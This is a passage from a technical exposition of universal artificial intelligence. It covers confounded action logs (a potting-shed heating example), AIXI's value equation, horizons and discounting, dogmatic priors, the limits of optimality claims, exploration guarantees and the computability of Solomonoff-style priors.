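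A designer could instead condition the ordinary universal prior on the complete log, actions included. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined an agent that does so. Each proposed action shifts weight toward the programs that gave it high probability. They prove that the predictions can fail even in an environment that just returns each action as the next observation. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the total probability of the correct observations tends to zero, whereas the mixture that takes actions as inputs always keeps that probability above some fixed positive number. The result does not rule out every joint model. The sequence is adversarial, and the agent might never produce it. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1, as Solomonoff did, also removes the failure in every deterministic environment,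 but whether it helps in random ones is an open problem.

### The heating log

Treating actions as inputs prevents false inferences from the search's own choices, but it does not remove the bias in a record where someone else chose the actions for reasons the log omits.

Suppose a potting shed's log records one heating switch setting and one temperature per day for a year. The shed averages 17 degrees with the heating on and 21 with it off, because the operator heats on cold days. Half the days are cold and half are mild, and the heating adds 9 degrees. The shed is therefore 7 degrees unheated and 16 heated on a cold day, and 22 unheated and 31 heated on a mild day. The operator judges the weather by looking at the sky and gets it wrong one day in fifteen, so heated days average (14 × 16 + 31)/15 = 17 degrees and unheated days average (14 × 22 + 7)/15 = 21. The log doesn't record the weather,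 but each day's input includes a label showing whether the operator or somebody else set the switch.

The shorter of two programs gives a heated day 16 degrees with probability 14/15 and 31 degrees with probability 1/15. It gives an unheated day 22 or 7 degrees with the same probabilities, and it ignores the label. In this program, heating cools the shed. The other program is 30 bits longer and includes hidden weather. On the operator's days, it draws weather that suits the switch setting with probability 14/15. On all other days, it draws cold or mild weather with equal probability. Every day, it adds 9 degrees if the heating is on.

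| | Heating on | Heating off |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the log | 17 | 21 |
| Short program, controller sets the switch | 17 | 21 |
| Weather program, controller sets the switch | 23.5 | 14.5 |

The two programs assign identical probabilities to every day in the log, so the short one keeps the lead of 2³⁰ to 1, about a billion to one, that its length gave it. A search for the warmest shed leaves the heating off all year; the predicted average is 21 degrees, but the actual average is 14.5. Ten more years of the same log would not change the ratio. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about learning from demonstrations: even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not help, because the hidden factor affected all of it.

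A third program has the right physics but no account of the operator. It draws the weather by coin toss every day and adds 9 degrees for heating, so its advice would be correct. But it gives the usual readings probability 1/2, where the other two give them 14/15. On the operator's days it falls behind them by 0.65 bits a day on average, or about 236 bits over the year. To predict a log like this well, a program with the right physics must also model the operator's habits, but one with a false law of heating can make the same predictions and be shorter.

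Suppose that a coin toss sets the switch each morning. A heated day then gives 16 or 31 degrees equally often. A reading of 31 multiplies the weather program's odds by 7.5, because the short program gave it a probability of only 1/15. A reading of 16 multiplies them by 0.54. The average gain is one bit per day, on heated and unheated days alike, so the weather program catches up after about 30 days. Luck can easily move the total by 10 bits in either direction in that time, but after 60 days the weather program leads by 30 bits on average. The controller the search selects should carry the same label as the coin, because it too sets the switch without any information about the sky, and a new label would be an input that the record had never contained.

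### Inputs nobody has tried

The heating log is a special case of a general limit. Solomonoff's bound on total prediction error carries over to interactive models with almost no change to the proof. Hutter remarks that the actions are "pure spectators" in this proof, because they appear on both sides of the ratio between the true probability and the mixture's and have no effect. The bound therefore covers only the actions actually supplied. It limits the error on x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on along one history, but not the error in predicting what the system would have done under other inputs.

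Suppose that nobody has ever opened the greenhouse vents more than halfway. Two programs that agree up to halfway and differ beyond it will fit every log equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same as in the prior. Yet a search over all policies includes policies that open the vents fully on any day of the year. A search for the best policy mostly has to evaluate inputs outside the record, since a policy that repeated the record would bring no improvement.

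*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves the corresponding result for agents. If the true environment is in the mixture, the agent's predicted value for the policy it follows converges to the true value. Its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong forever, and it may never take them because those estimates are mistakenly low. *Exploration Potential* (2016) concludes from this that an agent can learn to predict its own results without its model of the environment converging to the truth.

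Overestimates are more dangerous, as in the case of the grey mould. If 1,000 untried settings would all produce the same temperature, and a model's errors about them are independent with a typical size of 2 degrees, the model will overestimate the temperature of the setting it ranks warmest by about 6.5 degrees. Averaging over the whole mixture reduces this effect, because an extreme prediction from one program with little weight barely changes the average. But averaging cannot remove the effect when the programs with the most weight share an error, as they would in the heating log.

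A policy specifies what to do after every possible history, so the one that the search selects may correct its own mistakes. In the potting shed, leaving the heating off produces readings of 7 degrees on half of the days. The short program gave those readings a probability of 1/15, so a month of the controller's own decisions provides about as much evidence against it as a month of decisions made by coin toss. If there is no simpler explanation for the cold days, the controller would then turn the heating on. This correction works only if the controller can recover from the mistake. Hutter's simplest counterexample has two possible worlds and two first actions. In each world, one action leads to the highest reward forever and the other to none, and the worlds differ only in which action is which. No policy can do well in both, because the observations show which world it is only after the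 first action has fixed the rewards.

### Three remedies and their prices

Randomising the inputs is the most reliable remedy, because a coin toss is unrelated to the weather and to anything else that the log omits. But on about half the days, the toss sets the potting shed's switch to the position that the operator would normally have avoided. A 30-day trial therefore includes about 15 days at 7 or 31 degrees, which the seedlings may not survive. Smaller changes are safer but provide less evidence per day. With ordinary measurement noise, that evidence is proportional to the square of the change, so a trial with a third of the heat takes about nine times as long.

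Experimenters also cannot randomise over every possible input. Hutter considers an agent that lives for perhaps 2³² cycles and chooses among about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible outputs in each. Experiments cover only a tiny sample of the inputs, so predictions for the rest depend on the preference for short programs. Some inputs are also too dangerous to try even once. Catt reports a proof that an agent guaranteed to reach optimal behaviour in the long run, whatever its environment, will eventually be incapacitated, because the guarantee requires it to keep trying things.

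**Wider records** address the cause of the problem. Schulte and Poupart (2024) show in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that predictions from a log give the true effects of actions if the log contains everything that influenced the choice of action. A machine that learns from its own experiments meets this condition automatically, because it has access to the reasons for its decisions. Records of Go masters' games also meet it, because both players see the whole board. A log of a human driver does not meet it if the log includes the speeds and positions of other cars but omits the brake light the driver was responding to on the car in front.

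In the potting shed, adding an outdoor thermometer would be enough. A program that uses its readings can predict the indoor temperature exactly, and it gains about 0.35 bits a day on the short program, which ignores them. If it is 30 bits longer, it catches up in about 85 days, without experiments that could freeze the seedlings. But this works only if the operator sometimes misjudges the weather. An operator who never did would never heat on a mild day or leave a cold one unheated, and the log would then fit the theory that the heating does nothing. The log also can't show whether it includes everything that mattered. The operator may have been relying on a weather forecast or responding to the owner's complaints. Ortega and colleagues observe that rich observations often contain the hidden factor implicitly, which is a reason to add many sensors even when nobody can say what each one is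 for.

**Restricting the search to familiar actions** requires no new data. The designer limits the candidates to policies that act as the operator might have acted. This fails for the heating log. The operator switched the heating off on half of all days, so that action is familiar and the restriction doesn't exclude the disastrous policy. Leaving the heating off on a cold day is unfamiliar, but the record can't show that until it includes the weather.

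Once it does, the designer still has to choose a threshold. Suppose that a policy may take an action only where the operator took it at least 10% of the time in the same weather. The operator makes each mistake less often than that, so only one action remains in each kind of weather, and the search can only copy the operator without the mistakes. At a threshold of 5%, every action is allowed again and the restriction has no effect. A real greenhouse has more controls and finer settings, so there will usually be options between these extremes, but the search still misses some improvements by staying where the record supports its predictions. The Mentee agent in Catt's thesis doesn't fix the limit in advance. It explores only by following a human mentor's policy, eventually learns to do better than the mentor, and asks for advice less often over time. In simulated mazes with traps, it outperformed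 agents that explore everything. It needs a mentor who behaves safely and is available throughout, so a finished record can't replace the mentor.

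## Adding rewards and stating the task

An interactive model gives a probability for every log the greenhouse might produce under given settings, but searching for the best policy also requires a measure of which logs are better. The simplest way to provide one is to include a number in the log at every step.

### Rewards in the record

A *reward-bearing model* is an interactive model that returns a numerical reward with each observation. The earlier formulas stay the same, except that each x now stands for an observation and its reward. A program loses weight for predicting the wrong rewards, just as it would for predicting the wrong temperatures.

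The rewards might come from the owner, who types in a mark out of ten every evening, or from a formula that subtracts the day's costs from the day's sales. A formula leaves less to infer, because the programs have to predict only the sales and the costs. If the owner gives marks, each program contains its own rule for how the marks would change under settings that nobody has tried. But the marks can reflect things that no sensor detects, such as flavour. Either number can fail to measure what the owner wants, however well the programs predict it.

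In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter assumes that rewards lie between zero and a fixed maximum, that there are finitely many possible actions and observations, and that the horizon is finite. These assumptions guarantee that a best policy exists. Catt shows that an agent whose only rewards are zero and one can eventually learn as well as an agent with more possible rewards, although in some situations two values can't convey all the necessary information.

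### The value of a policy

Suppose the record has ended and n steps remain. The *value* of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(ν | record) · Vν(π), summed over every program ν,

where Vν(π) is the expected total r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ when π supplies the actions and ν returns the observations and rewards. The whole task is then

π* = argmax V(π), over all policies π.

In the greenhouse score, the posterior mixture replaces the unknown probabilities of the logs, and the sum of the rewards replaces the profit function. Fixing the reference machine, the record, its format and n then gives every symbol a definite meaning.

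A small example shows what the formula favours. A machine has two buttons, L and R. The record contains ten presses of L, each with a reward of 1, and no presses of R. We assume only three programs matter.

| Program | Length in bits | Posterior weight | Payment for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every press pays 1 | 8 | 32/37 | 1 |
| L pays 1, R pays 0 | 11 | 4/37 | 0 |
| L pays 1, R pays 5 | 13 | 1/37 | 5 |

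All three programs predicted the record with certainty, so their weights depend only on their lengths. If one press remains, L is worth 1, and R is worth (32 × 1 + 4 × 0 + 1 × 5)/37, which is also 1.

With two presses left, the buttons are no longer tied. Pressing L twice is worth 2. Pressing R first is worth 1 on the first press and also shows which program is right. If R gave 5, the best second press is R again. If it gave 0, the best second press is L, and if it gave 1, the buttons are equally good. The second press is therefore worth (32 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 5)/37 = 41/37, and the total is 78/37, or about 2.11. The additional 4/37 is the *value of information*, the expected gain from basing a later choice on the result of an earlier one. Trying R first scores higher because the candidates are policies, which can respond to what they observe, and not because the formula includes a bonus for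 curiosity.

### Hutter's equation, symbol by symbol

AIXI is the agent that always follows a policy of this kind. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its action at step k in one line:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over the programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. It is easiest to read from the right:

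- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the prior weight of the program q, whose length is ℓ(q) bits.
- The condition on U keeps only the programs that print exactly this sequence of observations and rewards when the reference machine runs them on these actions. The first k − 1 entries in the sequence are the record, so this condition also does the conditioning.
- The square bracket is the total reward from the present step, k, to the last step, m. Past rewards don't count.
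- Each Σ(or) averages over what the environment might return at that step, and each max(a) selects the best action for that step.
- The argmax at the front returns the best action for step k, where a max would return its value.

The equation doesn't divide by the probability of the record, because that probability is the same for every action. With one press left in the two-button example, the right-hand side equals 37 × 2⁻¹³ for both buttons.

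The max and Σ signs alternate in the order in which the agent makes choices and receives observations. If all the choices came first, the agent would have to commit to a fixed sequence of presses, and each of the four possible sequences (LL, LR, RL and RR) is worth 2. If all the choices came last, the agent would know before its first press which program was right, and the value would be 82/37. The correct value is between these, at 78/37. Yudkowsky (2015) describes the same feature by saying that AIXI chooses its next action assuming that its future selves will also update on what they see and maximise reward up to the horizon.

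*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* includes a theorem that the argmax over policies and Hutter's equation lead to the same actions if the last step is fixed in advance. The argmax chooses a complete policy before the first step, while Hutter's equation chooses one action at a time, after seeing the result of the previous one. Waiting for the result gives no advantage because a policy already specifies what to do after every possible result.

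They differ more when the search is imperfect. Pressing L twice falls short of the best policy by 4/37, or about 0.11, so a search that may miss the maximum by 0.11 could return it. More generally, a nearly optimal policy can do anything after histories that have very little probability under the mixture. Running a new search at every step avoids this, because each search starts from the history that occurred, however unlikely it was. But then somebody must keep the search running alongside the greenhouse for the whole year. The number of policies also grows very quickly with the number of presses. With two buttons and three possible payments, there are 16 policies for two presses and 2²⁹⁵²⁴ for ten.

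### How far ahead to count

In Hutter's equation, the horizon ends at a fixed last step m, which he calls the agent's lifetime. The horizon has to be long enough for the effects of an action to show up in the rewards. In Hutter's example, an agent plays chess repeatedly and receives a reward only when it wins. If it counts only the next reward, it plays very badly, but with a horizon much longer than a typical game, it tries to win as many games as possible.

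Designers might prefer a sliding horizon, which always covers the next h steps. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) warns that this makes an agent's plans inconsistent over time. Suppose a grower has a single crop to sell, and its price is 1 on day 1 and rises by 1 every day. With a sliding horizon of three days, the best plan on day 1 is to sell on day 3. On day 2 it is to sell on day 4, and so on, so the grower never sells. With a fixed last day, such as day 30, the best plan is always to sell on day 30.

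If every future reward counts equally and there is no last step, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward at step t is 1 − 1/t. The agent can always get a larger reward by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

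*Discounting* is the usual solution for an unlimited future. It multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so the infinite sum stays finite. Delaying a reward by a day always reduces it by the same proportion, which keeps plans consistent. With γ = 0.9, the grower gains from waiting another day as long as 0.9(t + 1) is greater than t. This stops being true on day 9, so on every earlier day the grower plans to sell on day 9.

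A lifetime and a discount factor can also appear together, as in the version of Hutter's equation in *Quantum AIXI* (2025). The discount factor acts like a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Leike and Hutter prove that if two policies agree for the first k steps, their values differ by at most the share of the total discount weight that lies after step k. For γ = 0.99 and one step a day, everything after day 459 has less than 1% of the weight. So if a setting raised yields now but ruined the soil in two years, the damage would barely lower the setting's value.

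### Shortening one program

Now suppose that on a different reference machine, the program "L pays 1, R pays 0" is 9 bits long instead of 11. The weights become 32, 16 and 1 out of 49, and a single press of R is worth only 37/49. Trying R therefore costs 12/49 on average. The information adds 4/49 to the expected value of every later press, because the agent can switch to R if it turns out to pay 5. With n presses left, trying R first is worth

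37/49 + (n − 1) × 53/49,

which is greater than n only if n is greater than 4.

In this example, trying R raises expected reward only if n > 2^(c − b − 2), where b is the length of the program in which R gives 0 and c is the length of the program in which it gives 5. With discounting and no last step, 1/(1 − γ) replaces n. If the program in which R gives 5 is 22 bits longer than the other, the agent avoids R even with a million presses left. If R really gives 5, the agent loses about four million in reward by avoiding it.

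The agent won't discover its mistake later. Pressing L gives the same result under all three programs, so it never changes their weights. The number of remaining presses falls, or stays effectively the same with a constant discount factor. Trying R therefore never becomes worthwhile if it wasn't at the start.

A horizon that grows over time would solve the problem here, because trying R loses the reward from at most one press. It wouldn't help if the loss were permanent. Suppose the 9-bit program instead gives a reward of 1 for each press of L until the first press of R, and no reward after that. Over n presses, the expected total reward is then at most 37n/49 for trying R and n for staying with L, so no horizon is long enough to make trying R the better choice.

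### A reference machine that forbids exploring

Leike and Hutter proved a theorem about AIXI using this kind of trap. In their construction, described next, they scale rewards and values to lie between 0 and 1.

1. Choose any computable policy π, such as "always press L", any universal mixture ξ, and a small positive number ε.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent's actions agree with π. After the first disagreement, ν pays 0 forever.
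3. Form a new mixture, still universal, with weight 1/2 on ν and weight ε/2 on ξ.
4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give its observations the same probability, so ν keeps a posterior weight of 1/(1 + ε).
5. Departing from π is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), because ν pays nothing afterwards. Following π is worth as much as it was under ξ.

If the expected value of following π is greater than ε, the only optimal action is the one that π prescribes. For ε = 0.01, AIXI abandons π only if the expected reward from following it is 1% of the maximum or less. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect a *dogmatic prior*. They also show that, for a finite lifetime, every policy is the optimal one under some universal mixture.

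They also describe an *indifference prior*, under which every policy is optimal. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m steps, each program for the altered machine begins with m extra bits that specify the steps at which to swap the two actions. The mixture gives every pattern of swaps equal weight, so the agent's choices do not affect its expected rewards. This machine is easy to recognise as artificial, since it has no program of m bits or fewer.

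The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. It can imitate the original machine with a prefix of about −log₂ ε bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Those 7 bits add less than 2.5 to the bound on a predictor's total squared error over an infinite future, but they can determine what an agent does for its entire life. This is because a predictor sees the outcome whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the outcomes of the actions it takes.

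### Claims that AIXI is optimal

Hutter always qualified his claims for AIXI. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he wrote that AIXI would be a universally optimal agent if the theorems for prediction and for decision-making carried over to their combination. The 2012 overview listed the results he considered proved. AIXI was *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A variant was *self-optimising*, meaning its average reward eventually matches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter added that AIXI was probably optimal in stronger senses too.

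Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal if the environments include all computable ones. If policies A and B act differently after some history, there is an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what A would do and 0 forever if it doesn't. A gets more reward than B in that environment, so B does not Pareto dominate A. This is true even if A always presses L or does nothing.

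The theorem about self-optimising agents holds only for sets of environments in which some policy can succeed in every environment. The set of all computable environments doesn't qualify, because it includes Hutter's two worlds that require opposite first actions, and no policy can succeed in both. *Quantum AIXI* still describes AIXI as Pareto optimal and self-optimising, citing Hutter's original definitions.

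AIXI also has the highest possible *Legg–Hutter intelligence*, a score that averages a policy's value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents this as AIXI's guarantee of optimality, noting that AIXI is the measure's upper bound by definition. This is true when AIXI and the score use the same reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the score uses another. They also prove that under a suitable machine, doing nothing scores almost as high as possible. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that no optimality result for it is both nontrivial and independent of the machine.

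The argmax over policies is still a valid definition despite this result, because it specifies a definite policy (or set of tied policies). But the user no longer has a general reason to believe that this policy will do well in the real greenhouse. That belief has to rest on the particular machine and the particular record.

### How much should a designer worry about the machine?

Hutter's 2012 definition allows "any reasonable U", and one could argue that nobody would choose a machine with a short program for eternal punishment. A rule to exclude such machines could require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. Somebody would still have to choose the standard machine, and the limit on length would have to be strict, because the dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of only 7 bits in one direction and, in the other, one little longer than a description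 of π and of the original machine.

The designer of the greenhouse task has a better reply because, unlike AIXI, which starts with no history, the designer can arrange for the record to include the actions that matter. In the two-button example, a single recorded press of R would eliminate two of the three programs, and both machines would then give the same recommendation. Similarly, one recorded departure from π with a normal reward rules out any program that punishes every departure.

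No record can rule out a punishment that begins after the record ends. In a ten-year log with one entry a minute, a program needs about 22 bits to specify the date from which an untried action becomes a trap that permanently lowers rewards. An ordinary programming language gives such a program little weight, and it gives similar weight to programs in which the action leads to lasting riches. The two possibilities balance only if current rewards are near the middle of the range. If the greenhouse earns 90 out of a possible 100 points, a permanent trap would lower the reward by 90 and a permanent windfall would raise it by 10, so it would take nine windfall programs to offset one trap program of equal weight. Even if the language favours neither kind of program, the formula therefore favours caution about permanent changes when things are going well, which many owners would endorse anyway.

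Some restricted settings avoid the problem. With a horizon of one step, AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences, because later punishments don't affect its choice. Another exception is the class of *ergodic Markov decision processes*, in which the next result depends only on the current state and the latest action, and the agent can always get back to any state. In these processes, the optimal policy under the mixture approaches the best possible value if the effective horizon grows without limit. A greenhouse in which plants can die is not in this class.

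### Weaker guarantees and added exploration

Several theorists have tried to define a weaker kind of optimality that some agent can achieve in every computable environment. *Strong asymptotic optimality* requires the gap between the policy's value and the best possible value to shrink to zero over time. *Weak asymptotic optimality* requires only that the average of this gap over time shrink to zero. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI has neither property. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp has the weak one, whichever reference machine it uses, because it periodically stops maximising reward and explores.

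No deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, but Catt describes a randomised agent, Inq, that is. Inq sometimes goes on an "expedition", a run of actions chosen to change its posterior weights as much as possible on average. In Catt's tests in simulated mazes, Inq performed better than BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which picks a program at random according to the posterior weights and acts for a while as if that program were true.

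A cruder way to explore is to be *ε-greedy*, which means taking the action that seems best on most steps and a random action on a small fraction of them. If a controller presses R at random on one press in a hundred, it has a 95% chance of having tried R within 300 presses, whatever the lengths of the programs. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies this idea to Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict the value of its own actions instead of planning through all possible futures. With random exploration, Self-AIXI eventually comes within a fixed distance of the best possible value, and that distance depends on how often it explores. The paper also reports that a 2023 proof of Self-AIXI's optimality without added exploration relied on unjustified assumptions. This weakens *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), which uses the 2023 result to argue that a different exploration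 method preserves AIXI's optimality.

These guarantees have a serious weakness, because they compare the agent only with the best policy available from its current situation. If the agent is in a trap where no action earns any reward, it is already doing as well as any policy could. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can therefore satisfy the weak condition by entering traps. BayesExp will even take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. Catt's result that such agents eventually become incapacitated concerns the same weakness.

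An asymptotic guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular year, and the greenhouse task usually lasts only one or two. A designer can still use the idea behind the guarantee by asking the search for the best policy among those that, on 1% of days, choose at random from a list of settings known to be safe. This restriction is easy to state formally. It slightly lowers the expected reward under the mixture but gives some protection against a badly chosen machine.

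### When the probabilities add up to less than 1

Some programs stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. How we interpret the missing probability makes little difference to prediction, and Leike and Hutter wrote that their results did not depend on it. But the interpretation can determine which action is best once the model has to assign values to actions.

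Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment permanently stops responding. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 has a value of 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on the rule for the missing probability.

| Rule for the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
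|---|---|---|
| The interaction ends, and nothing more pays | 1 | 2/3 |
| Assume the worst continuation with permitted rewards | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignore it, and rescale the rest to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first rule treats the missing probability as a chance of death. The second rule comes from the theory of imprecise probability and treats the missing probability as complete ignorance. It uses a set of distributions, each of which divides up the missing probability differently. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its lowest expected value over this set, which is called a Choquet integral. Here the permitted rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The third rule is Solomonoff's rescaling, which in effect ignores any program that has stopped producing output.

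If 0 is also a permitted reward, the worst continuation has a reward of 0, so the second rule gives the same values as the first. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this holds whenever 0 is the smallest permitted reward. Adding 0 to the permitted rewards would therefore reduce the value of action 2 from 4/3 to 2/3 and reverse the choice, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0.

Under the first rule, adding a constant to every reward can also change the best policy, which it wouldn't do in an environment that never stops. If we subtract 3 from each reward in the example, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always taking action 1 is then worth −2, and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, partly because it soon ends the losses. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that agents with only negative rewards can be suicidal in this sense. A designer who scores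 the greenhouse by its costs could get a controller that seeks out whatever makes the programs stop.

Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that their rule is the right one. They know of no strong argument that a program's silence corresponds to the agent's death, and they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Their rule does have the technical advantage that, for utilities that are continuous, nonnegative and can be approximated from below, a program can also approximate the worst-case values from below. Under the death reading, this can fail when some rewards are negative. They also allow any continuous function of the whole history in place of the sum of rewards, so the designer can score a complete log directly.

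A long record reduces the missing probability for familiar actions, because it rules out programs that stop producing output during the record. It doesn't rule out programs that stop only after an untried action. For example, we can add an 11-bit program to the original two-button example, where the permitted rewards are 0, 1 and 5. In the new program, L gives a reward of 1, and pressing R makes the program run forever without an answer. The weights are now 32, 4, 1 and 4 out of 41. Under the death rule or the worst-case rule, trying R first and then choosing the better button is worth n − 4/41 over n presses, so L is better for every n. Under the rescaling rule, the new program drops out of the calculation for R, and trying R first is better whenever at least two presses remain.

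## Making the definition finite and searching it

In the last example, we assumed we knew that one program ran forever after a press of R. No method can determine for every program whether it runs forever, so to use the definition on a real machine, we have to replace it with something a machine can calculate.

### Why no program can calculate the prior

A machine can start to calculate M(x), the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. It runs all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it eventually gets arbitrarily close to M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is at any given moment. For the record 01010101, programs A, B and C contributed 137/2¹⁷, or about 0.001. Suppose another program, 6 bits long, has run for a billion steps without printing anything. If it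 eventually prints the record, it will add 1/64, about fifteen times as much as the other three together. Deciding in general whether such a program will ever print the record is as hard as Turing's halting problem.

Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a proof that doesn't mention halting and shows where the difficulty comes from.

1. Suppose that some program could calculate the prior's probability for each next bit.
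2. A second program could then call the first one and always print a bit to which the prior gave probability 1/2 or less.
3. The prior's probability for the first n bits of this output is therefore at most 2⁻ⁿ.
4. But the second program has a fixed length of, say, 10,000 bits. By dominance, the prior gives its output a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, however long the output becomes. This contradicts step 3 as soon as n exceeds 10,000.

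This proof uses only the prior's guarantee for every computable sequence, so any other formula with the same guarantee would also be uncomputable. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) points out a similar limit on how fast its own priors can be computed. Because those priors succeed on all sequences that a program can print reasonably fast, no program can compute the priors themselves reasonably fast.

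### Degrees of uncomputability

A quantity is *limit computable* if some program prints an endless series of estimates that converge to it. The estimates carry no margin of error, so a user who stops the program early doesn't know how good the latest one is. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of prediction or action should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary machine can't approximate anything beyond that level. Going further requires a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that always knows whether a program will stop. (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* opens its chapter on computability with a joke of Hutter's: "I simply keep a few spare halting oracles around.")

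| Quantity | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|
| M(x) | Approach it from below |
| Probability of the next bit, given the record | Converge to it, with estimates that may rise and fall |
| M without the programs that stop printing | On some reference machines, not even converge |
| Nearly optimal policy, finite horizon | Converge to one |
| Nearly optimal policy, unlimited horizon, Hutter's original definition | On some reference machines, not even converge |

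The probability of the next bit is harder to approximate than M(x) because it is a ratio of two running totals, and the ratio can rise or fall even though both totals only rise. The third row is relevant to how a designer handles the missing probability discussed earlier. Deleting every program that eventually falls silent makes the prior harder to approximate, whereas Solomonoff's rescaling leaves it limit computable.

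*On the Computability of AIXI* proves that no reference machine makes AIXI computable. The proof reverses the dogmatic prior by using an environment that rewards the agent for departing from a policy instead of punishing it. This environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever after the agent first does anything else. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, a program could also compute this environment, which would then have some positive weight w in the mixture. AIXI's predictions about its own path become accurate over time, so in this environment it would come to expect almost no reward from following its policy, while departing would be worth at least w. AIXI would therefore depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

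Requiring exact optimality also causes a problem when actions tie. In the original two-button example, L and R were each worth exactly 1 when a single press remained. As a program refined its estimates of the two values, the difference would shrink towards zero, but the program could never rule out a tiny real difference. Accepting any policy within a small ε of the best removes this problem. With an unlimited horizon, Hutter's original formula is also faulty because it counts rewards only in histories that never end. An agent using it would choose a tiny reward in an interaction that continues over a reward of 1 that ends the interaction. If the formula instead counts each reward as it arrives, and no reward is negative, a nearly optimal policy is limit computable even with an unlimited horizon.

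Limit computability is still a weak property. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls the convergence extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

### Capping length and time

The most direct remedy is to keep only some of the programs. Hutter defines a mixture of those that are at most l bits long and calculate their probabilities within t steps. For a record of k steps, the calculation takes about 2^l · t · k steps times the number of possible observations. This number is finite, so the calculation would finish if given enough time.

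Much of the theory still applies. The capped mixture dominates every program it contains, and Solomonoff's bound requires only dominance. If a program of ℓ bits within the caps computes the true distribution, the total expected squared error is still at most 0.35ℓ.

If no program within the caps computes the true distribution, the total error may grow without limit. Suppose the best permitted program's log loss averages 0.001 bits more per recorded bit than the true distribution's. Over the greenhouse's 168 million bits a year, the extra loss is 168,000 bits, so the bound on total squared error rises by about 58,000 every year instead of staying fixed. That is only about 0.00035 per bit, so the loss may hardly matter for ordinary forecasting.

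The time limit is harmful mainly because it excludes programs that simulate physics in detail. A greenhouse with 400 cubic metres of air contains about 10²⁸ gas molecules. A program might state the laws of their motion in a few thousand bits, draw their unknown starting positions at random, and update each molecule 10¹⁵ times a minute, which is coarse by the standards of molecular simulation. It would then need about 10⁴³ steps per reading. A cap of 10¹⁵ steps gives the program zero weight, however short it is and however well it would predict. Hutter gives the chemistry of biomolecules as an example of an environment that is hard to calculate in this way.

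The programs that remain describe average temperatures and flows, as engineers do. They can match the physics closely under the conditions in the record. The difference appears under settings that nobody has tried. A detailed simulation that included a few spores of grey mould would show them spreading in saturated air, as a consequence of the same chemistry that explains the rest of the log. A formula for average crop growth has no such consequence unless somebody's record has already forced it in. So the cap weakens the defined model in the very place where a search over policies depends on it most. (Some designers want a time limit for a different reason, as a defence against programs that simulate whole worlds, which a later section takes up.)

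### Weighting programs by speed

A more gradual method gives slow programs less weight instead of removing them. Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior* in 2002, defining it with a procedure that runs in phases. In phase i, the procedure runs each program of length ℓ ≤ i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. A program that takes twice as long finishes one phase later, and each phase has half the weight of the one before.

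Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, the resulting prior is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the time that p takes to print x. They propose a variant that counts the length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

S_Kt penalizes doubling the running time as much as adding one bit to the program. The strings that no program can print within t steps have a total prior probability of at most 1/t. The choice of formula can change which program ranks first, as in this comparison of a short, slow program with a longer, faster one.

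| Weight under | 100 bits, 2⁴⁰ steps | 120 bits, 2¹⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁰ |
| S_Kt | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ | 2⁻¹³⁰ |
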